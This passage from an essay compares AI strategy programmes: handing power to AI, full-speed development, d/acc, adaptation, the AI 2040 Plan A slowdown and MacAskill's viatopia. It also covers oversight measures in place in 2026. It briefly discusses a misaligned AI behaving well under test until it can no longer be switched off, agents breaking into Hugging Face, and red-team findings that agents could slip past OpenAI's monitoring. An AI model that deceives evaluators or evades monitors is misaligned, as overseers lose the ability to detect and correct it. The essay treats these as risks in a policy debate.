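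The lives lost by keeping the veto then have to be weighed against the risk it removes. In a country of 50 million people, a yearly chance of about 1 in 17,000 that the system would kill everyone would cancel out the 3,000 lives saved by giving up the veto. Nobody knows how to show that an AI system with permanent power is safer than that. If the system controls only hospitals and people can switch it off, the worst case is much milder, and keeping the veto may not justify losing 3,000 lives. Giving up the veto can therefore be reasonable in some places, especially where a failure would do limited harm and doctors can easily take back control.

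Supporters of handover also argue that keeping the veto is dangerous too. A human ruler might use it to turn the system against opponents, or a rival country might gain an advantage by removing its own veto. Mowshowitz thinks every alternative to handover he has seen is either worse or too unstable to last. If he is right, a superintelligence that advises and obeys people isn't really a long-term option.

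### Whether any test could be enough

Opponents of handover can answer that there may be no way to test whether an irreversible transfer of power is safe. Engineers can test a bridge with a heavy load before opening it because the load strains the bridge in the same way traffic will. But any test of an AI system before the handover takes place while people can still switch it off, and a system with bad aims would have good reason to behave well until they no longer could. Models already sometimes recognise tests, and a simulated handover would help only if the system couldn't tell it from a real one.

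Better methods for reading a system's aims from its internal workings could reduce this problem. But the aims would also have to last. If an AI government had a 0.1% chance each year of turning irreversibly bad, through a fault or a badly designed successor, the chance of it doing so within 1,000 years would be about 63%. Human governments turn bad much more often, but so far people have eventually been able to replace them.

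Nobody can prove that human rule is safe either. It could lead to a nuclear war or an engineered plague, which could also be irreversible. Suppose that human rule carries a 0.5% chance of such a catastrophe each year, and that a permanent handover carries a one-time risk of 10%. After about 21 years, the cumulative risk from human rule would be greater. Someone who accepts these figures can't reject a handover merely because it might go wrong.

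People could also delay a handover instead of making it today or keeping human rule for ever. If they wait ten years, the risk from human rule over that time is about 5%. If they use those years to reduce the risk of a handover from 10% to 3%, the total risk is about 8%, which is better than the 10% risk of acting at once. If they can only reduce it to 7%, the total is between 11% and 12%, so waiting is worse. With these figures, ten more years of testing are worthwhile if they cut the risk of the handover at least roughly in half, to just over 5%. People could gather evidence by granting authority temporarily, with each grant ending unless they renew it, as long as some people kept practising the work and could really decide not to renew.

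This reasoning assumes that people will still be able to say no at the end of the ten years. Mowshowitz doubts this. Not building superintelligence is the only plan he knows of that avoids a handover and is less likely than a handover to end in disaster. Boaz Barak, a computer scientist whose proposal he discusses, hopes instead that people can use aligned AI systems to monitor and restrain misaligned ones. Mowshowitz says this approach would require a cap on the speed of progress, and that Barak doesn't know a good way to impose one. If neither a halt nor a cap is possible, people may face a choice about handover when they can no longer realistically refuse.

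## What each stance implies for developing AI

Whether people can still refuse a handover depends on how they develop AI until then. Five groups have proposed programmes for developing it, based on different assumptions about AI's future. Governments and companies have to choose among these programmes before anyone knows which assumptions are true. It therefore matters how bad the consequences of each programme would be if its main assumption were false, and what evidence would reveal the mistake in time.

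### Full speed

In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, Andreessen (2023) claims that everything good depends on economic growth. Populations in rich countries are shrinking and natural resources are limited, so he thinks only technology can sustain growth indefinitely. He expects markets to spread the gains, citing an estimate by the economist William Nordhaus that the creators of a technology capture only about 2% of its economic value and everyone else gets the rest. If AI can cure diseases and prevent car crashes, slowing its development would cause preventable deaths, which Andreessen calls "a form of murder".

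His programme depends on people being able to repair whatever harm AI does. He argues that more technology can solve any material problem, including one that technology created, as vaccines did with pandemics and higher-yielding crops did with starvation. But humanity survived those problems long enough to solve them, and it might not get that chance after losing control of AI. He lists "existential risk" among the slogans of a campaign to demoralise society, and attacks the precautionary principle, under which people should hold back a technology until they know enough about its dangers. His main example is nuclear power, which is a good one because air pollution has killed people whom more nuclear plants could have saved. But leaded petrol is an equally good example of too little caution. Nordhaus's estimate doesn't support his case either, because it covers only the share of the benefits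 that a company keeps, and the company may pay for an equally small share of the damage it does.

Andreessen also says comparative advantage will keep employment high at any level of technology. David Ricardo's idea was that even someone who is best at everything gains by buying from others, since an hour spent on one task can't be spent on another. A surgeon who types faster than any secretary still does better to hire one and spend the time operating. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee a living wage. If an AI agent can do an hour of a clerk's work for 10 cents, and computing power is plentiful, no employer will pay the clerk much more than 10 cents an hour. Wages stay high only if computing power is scarce or customers want a person to do the work.

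Supporters of full speed want more power plants and data centres and fewer rules, and they have become better organised since 2023. In 2025 Andreessen's investment firm helped launch Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million to back candidates who oppose strict AI regulation. In January 2026 the firm reissued *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation between its two founders. Mechanize's founders want the same speed because they think full automation will come anyway. In Bostrom's models, moving fast is often best too, but usually with a pause before full deployment.

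If Andreessen's assumption is true, full speed brings cures and wealth sooner than the alternatives. If it is false, people could permanently lose control of their future, which later growth would not make up for. Supporters should therefore watch for failures that developers had strong commercial reasons to prevent, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. If a company spent weeks failing to shut down its own agents, that would be much stronger evidence that people can't count on repairing the damage. Several years of falling wages during rapid output growth would be evidence against the promise about jobs.

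### Protective technology first

Bostrom proposed differential technology development in 2002 as a way to have protection ready before the arrival of a dangerous technology that people can't hold back for ever. In late 2023 Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, expanded it into a broader programme called d/acc. The "acc" stands for acceleration, and the "d" for defensive, differential, decentralised and democratic.

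Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) updates the programme. It assumes that people can make defence easier than attack without handing more power to a central authority. Buterin thinks free societies depend on this because, where attack is easier, people live with a constant risk of disaster until somebody offers to protect them and then stays in charge. He doesn't want safety to depend on such protectors, who also make mistakes. The World Health Organization, for example, took years to acknowledge that Covid is airborne.

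He illustrates the programme with an imagined pandemic in 2042. Buildings already filter their air, and within a day of scientists identifying the virus, people can update their pocket air testers to detect it. About 60% of people put on a mask when the tester beeps and stay at home if they are infected, which is enough to end the outbreak.

A hypothetical example shows why he wants several defences at once. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others, and air filtering cuts this to 1.5. If 60% of people take precautions that prevent 70% of the infections they would otherwise pass on, the number falls to 1.5 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.7), or 0.87. Each round of infections is then smaller than the last, and the disease dies out. Without the filters, the same precautions would cut the number only to 1.74, and the disease would keep spreading. Neither defence requires knowing in advance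 who might release a virus.

Buterin wants similar protection for computers and public debate. Programmers can use formal verification, a mathematical proof that software does what it should, and social media users can attach corrections to misleading posts. When 80,000 Hours interviewed him, it also promoted a start-up programme for defensive technology.

The objection Buterin found most compelling came from AI safety researchers, who argued that if strong AI is three years away and superintelligence another three, there isn't time to build all these defences, so people must also slow down the dangerous work. His first answer is legal liability. Besides AI users and companies, he would consider holding the owners of any equipment that an AI system hijacks liable for the resulting disaster, which would give every laboratory and data centre a reason to improve its security. He prefers this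 to rules based on the cost of training a model, such as California's SB 1047 bill, which covered models that cost more than $100 million. The Chinese company DeepSeek soon trained a leading model for about $6 million, far below that threshold.

If liability isn't enough, Buterin would support a way to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies all signed a new authorisation each week. The signatures would work for every chip or for none, so no government could exempt its own army. But any one of the three bodies could halt most of the world's AI industry, and Buterin generally distrusts that kind of central power. He regards both liability and the chip controls as stopgaps, because a laptop may be able to do in five years what requires a supercomputer today.

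If defence turns out to be harder than Buterin hopes, the air filters will still have been worth buying, since they also remove smoke and pollen. Publishing powerful tools in fields where attack is naturally easier would be the serious mistake. For example, a freely available model might help a terrorist design a disease faster than others could prepare for it. Researchers could test whether attack is easier in a given field by giving defenders a new model a few months before giving it to attackers. If the attackers still kept winning, supporters of d/acc should put more effort into restricting dangerous tools.

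### Adaptation and resilience

In November 2026 Kapoor and colleagues announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. But they assume people and organisations will change more slowly, giving society time to prepare.

They think most people in the debate take only the technology's potential or only the obstacles to it seriously. Many AI executives see the potential but expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle. Some of the industry's strongest critics expect the same, so they concentrate on slowing the technology down. Other people understand the obstacles but want to keep existing jobs and rules as they are, even where the new technology is safer, as with self-driving cars.

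Their example is medicine, where AI may find promising drugs much faster but clinical trials still take years. Suppose (the figures are invented) that discovery takes four years and trials take eight. If AI cuts discovery to a month, a new drug still takes about eight years, or about four if regulators can also safely halve the length of trials. Kapoor and colleagues would therefore study how to reform the trials, for instance by doing more testing in computer simulations.

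They also plan to measure how close AI is to automating AI research, since this could greatly speed up progress. In their first tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that leading AI agents wrote. But in October, Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal* found that Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts on eight open-ended AI research tasks. Both results can be right, since choosing experiments is only part of research, but the remaining obstacles to automating it may not last long.

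*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's earlier essay, suggests that their view is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. Even if that is so, the view could still be right. A better objection is that slow adoption protects people only from harms that come through adoption. The agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need any organisation to adopt them first. If the worst dangers arise inside AI companies, this programme could leave society with better hospitals and courts but no way to stop a disaster at its source.

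Its supporters should change their minds if AI agents start to carry out whole research projects that experts accept and AI progress speeds up as a result, or if companies run almost entirely by AI begin to replace ordinary ones faster than regulators can respond. Most of the work on resilience would still be useful, but no longer enough.

### Slowing down

The most detailed plan for delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in July 2026. It describes, year by year, how the United States and China could agree in 2029 to regulate AI together and delay superintelligence until 2040. In the scenario, it would otherwise arrive in 2030. AI Futures Project calls this Plan A and stresses in its announcement that it is a recommendation, not a forecast. Vice President JD Vance read the group's previous scenario, *AI 2027*, according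 to Axios' *First look* (2026).

Plan A assumes that companies will probably build AI smarter than humans within one to ten years, and that people will lose control of it if the race continues. It doesn't expect any company to have enough of a lead to slow down by itself. Even if a company solved alignment, a tiny group of people could end up controlling the world's only superintelligent systems.

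In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains how the agreement could work between governments that don't trust each other. Few companies can design advanced AI chips and few factories can make them, so the two governments could control the supply of new ones. They would find existing chips through sales records and by looking for data centres that use as much electricity as a city, then move them to sites that the other country's inspectors can visit. The planners think this would account for 98.5% of the chips, and that a secret project using the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. In their summary of the plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial cost of the monitoring hardware at less than $10 billion.

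Companies stop training new models while the two governments negotiate, then resume under what the plan calls total research transparency. They publish their methods and let others examine their models, so that outsiders can notice dangerous research and governments can agree to ban it. They withhold the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because anyone who has them can run the model and remove its safeguards. The two governments set a limit on how capable AI may be and raise it together. In the mid-2030s they pause when AI reaches the level of the most brilliant humans and use it, inside guarded data centres, to study how to align stronger systems. The scenario ends with a partial handover, in which AI gets the final say over matters such as nuclear weapons while people continue to make policy.

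The planners don't want a much longer delay because they doubt that the agreement would last. The treaties that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons held for about thirty years, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for a much shorter time. Better chips would also make secret projects easier. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets out MIRI's stricter alternative, in which a coalition led by the United States and China would halt dangerous advances but let people keep using today's AI. According to passages from Plan A quoted in *a short summary of ai 2040 plan a*, a full stop is better if the agreement is stable and more capable AI wouldn't help much with safety research.

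### Doubts about Plan A

Plan A would deter cheating with a threat it calls mutually assured compute destruction. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, where the rival could quickly seize them. If the agreement collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips to keep the other from taking them.

*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan discusses this threat at length but says almost nothing about how the two countries would settle a disagreement before using it. In one episode, the American president and Xi Jinping yell at each other until they agree to ban a new training method. Nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch, whereas the warning of dangerous AI might come from a panel of experts who disagree. The critic also doubts that China would sign, because its leaders may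 not believe they are losing. China may be only about eight months behind in AI, and it leads in batteries, robots and electricity. One of Plan A's authors replied that even a loose arrangement would be better than the present race, and invited people to suggest a better arrangement.

The critic also worries about surveillance, because inspectors have to see what the chips are doing, so governments could read most of what people ask AI to do. The plan guarantees that companies won't keep records of users' requests on computing power equal to at most 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but it allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion without that guarantee. At those limits, the guarantee would cover about one millionth of the computing power. The author replied that Plan A would still work with far more private use, and that surveillance would be worse in a world where a few companies held all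 the power. Another reader answered that whoever carries out such a plan can leave out the parts that restrain them.

That last point is the most serious doubt about *Plan A*. The plan tries to spread power by letting dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders, but the governments running the scheme could drop the privacy rules and keep the monitoring. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) points out that nobody has worked through a rival plan in nearly as much detail, so the rivals may have similar faults that are harder to see.

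An agreement that breaks down could also be worse than no agreement. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that if a deal collapsed, the resumed race would be much faster and more dangerous. How much this matters depends on how high the risk of catastrophe would be without a deal.

| Risk with no agreement | Risk if an agreement collapses | Chance of lasting that makes the agreement worthwhile |
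|---|---|---|
| 70% | 90% | Above 24% |
| 10% | 50% | Above 89% |

A pessimist should therefore try for an agreement even if it will probably fail, while someone who thinks the default is fairly safe should want to be almost sure that the agreement will hold. If Plan A's assumption is false, the plan could create a new danger as well as delay benefits. Alexander thinks the delay would do little harm, since he expects even slowed-down AI to cure cancer by about 2035. But he admits that if AI produces only a few impressive inventions in the 2040s, he is wrong about everything.

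A marked slowdown in AI progress or a reliable way to check a powerful system's aims should therefore change the planners' minds. They could also learn a lot from a trial in which one team hides chips and another tries to find them. If the searchers often failed, the agreement would offer little protection against a secret project.

### Aiming for a much better future

MacAskill assumes that survival alone would achieve little of what is possible, and that early decisions could be hard to reverse. He proposes aiming first for viatopia, a safe and temporary state that keeps better futures open, so people don't need to agree now on which future is best.

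The United Nations shows how an early arrangement can last. In 1945 five countries obtained vetoes on its Security Council, and they still have them, partly because each can block any change to the rules. AI might preserve such arrangements for much longer, since an AI system that enforced a constitution wouldn't grow old or retire.

In *How to Make the Future Better*, another of Forethought's 2025 essays, MacAskill suggests ways to avoid such early lock-in. He wants safeguards to prevent a small group from using AI to seize power, and he wants new global institutions and major laws to expire unless renewed. He would also like governments to agree on who may use resources in space before anyone can take them, and to work out what rights digital beings should have. Governments have postponed such questions before. When they signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, seven countries had already claimed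 parts of Antarctica. The treaty neither accepted nor rejected their claims, which remain unsettled.

An expiry date gives people a chance to reconsider, but they may not use it. Britain's income tax returned in 1842 as a temporary measure, and Parliament still renews it every year. Keeping options open also requires someone strong enough to stop those who would close them, and that person or institution's power could become permanent.

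If lock-in is a long way off, people who follow this programme may spend years working out who should own galaxies while AI does more immediate harm. It would be worse if MacAskill were right about lock-in but wrong to hope that people would use the extra time well, because viatopia would then only postpone a struggle for power, perhaps until the weapons were more dangerous.

Researchers could get some early evidence by bringing together people with very different moral views, giving them excellent AI advisers and several months to talk, and seeing whether they move closer together or find bargains that all of them prefer. If neither happened, MacAskill should have less confidence in open-ended reflection and put more effort into securing particular protections now, such as a ban on making digital beings suffer. If people came to agree easily, there would be less need for a special programme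 to help them do so.

### The steering that exists in late 2026

None of the five programmes is in force, but governments and companies have adopted measures that resemble parts of them. In June 2026 an American executive order called for companies to voluntarily give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order says it creates no licensing requirement. Yet on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the release of GPT-5.6 at first, at the government's request. A legal analysis in Lawfare in October called the result a licensing system in practice.

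This arrangement is closest to slowing down, since the government can hold back a model. It could also serve adaptation if officials used the 30 days to help hospitals and banks fix the weaknesses a new model can exploit. But it lacks the openness that Plan A depends on. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about how the arrangement works, and no other country helps check the models.

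Outside evaluators have also begun to work inside the laboratories. In October, Anthropic gave six people from METR access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can remove narrow pieces of confidential information. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR and three other organisations, which may publish their own findings but must work within an agreed scope. These arrangements suit adaptation because they produce evidence about what AI can do. They also suit slowing down, because they give evaluators experience that inspectors would need under any treaty.

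Such access has already shown some sign of working. Researchers from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks testing how OpenAI monitors its own agents. They found several ways for agents to escape notice, and that nobody was monitoring reinforcement learning runs when the testing began. OpenAI now monitors every such run for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI agreed to the test, and a company with more to hide might refuse.

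The European Union's AI Act is a law, so companies can't opt out. Its duties for high-risk AI, such as systems used in hiring and policing, include keeping records and allowing human oversight. This makes the Act mainly a tool for adaptation, though it has separate rules for general-purpose models. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Supporters of full speed can welcome the delay, but it means that people who rely on ordinary regulation to make the default safe must wait at least another year for an important part of it.

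### Shared measures and remaining conflicts

Some measures make sense under several programmes. Better vaccines, cleaner air and more secure software are central to d/acc and also help society adapt. Supporters of full-speed development can build and sell them. People who want to slow AI down also need them, in case an agreement to do so fails.

Openness about research also has wide support. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* argues that openness would let people learn which methods are frightening and stop using them. Even the critic who fears Plan A's surveillance likes its proposals to let outsiders see how companies train their models and to narrow the gap between the AI companies use internally and the AI they sell. Supporters of full-speed development are most likely to object, because companies would have to give up valuable secrets.

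Research on how to verify an agreement has a similar appeal, because it costs little compared with data centres and doesn't commit anyone to a pause. Buterin makes this argument for his chip scheme, saying that merely being able to pause would do developers little harm. Someone who thinks a pause will probably be unnecessary can still want the option, particularly if the equipment takes a year or two to develop.

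Other choices divide the programmes more sharply.

| Choice | Who tends to favour it | Who tends to oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Letting anyone download the most capable models | Many supporters of full speed and d/acc | Plan A's authors |
| Limiting how capable new models may be | Plan A's authors and MIRI | Supporters of full speed |
| Paying everyone an income from AI's profits | Plan A's authors | Andreessen |
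| Giving AI lasting authority once it is aligned | Plan A's authors | People who want such decisions to remain reversible |

The programmes differ on whether success includes the state paying everyone an income. In Plan A, the government pays each American $25,000 in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, because AI has taken most office jobs and made the economy enormously richer. Andreessen thinks a universal income would turn people into "zoo animals to be farmed by the state". He expects people to keep working, so he sees no need for it.

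People who agree that a global pause would be best still disagree about what a careful company should do without one. Some think it should stop work immediately and warn the public, whatever its rivals do. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) argues that this would give up the best fallback. If no agreement is possible, Alexander wants the most safety-minded companies to be ahead, so that they can pause together for as long as their lead lasts and use that time to work on alignment. But they must keep racing now to have a lead, and if their rivals speed up in response, a global pause becomes harder to reach.
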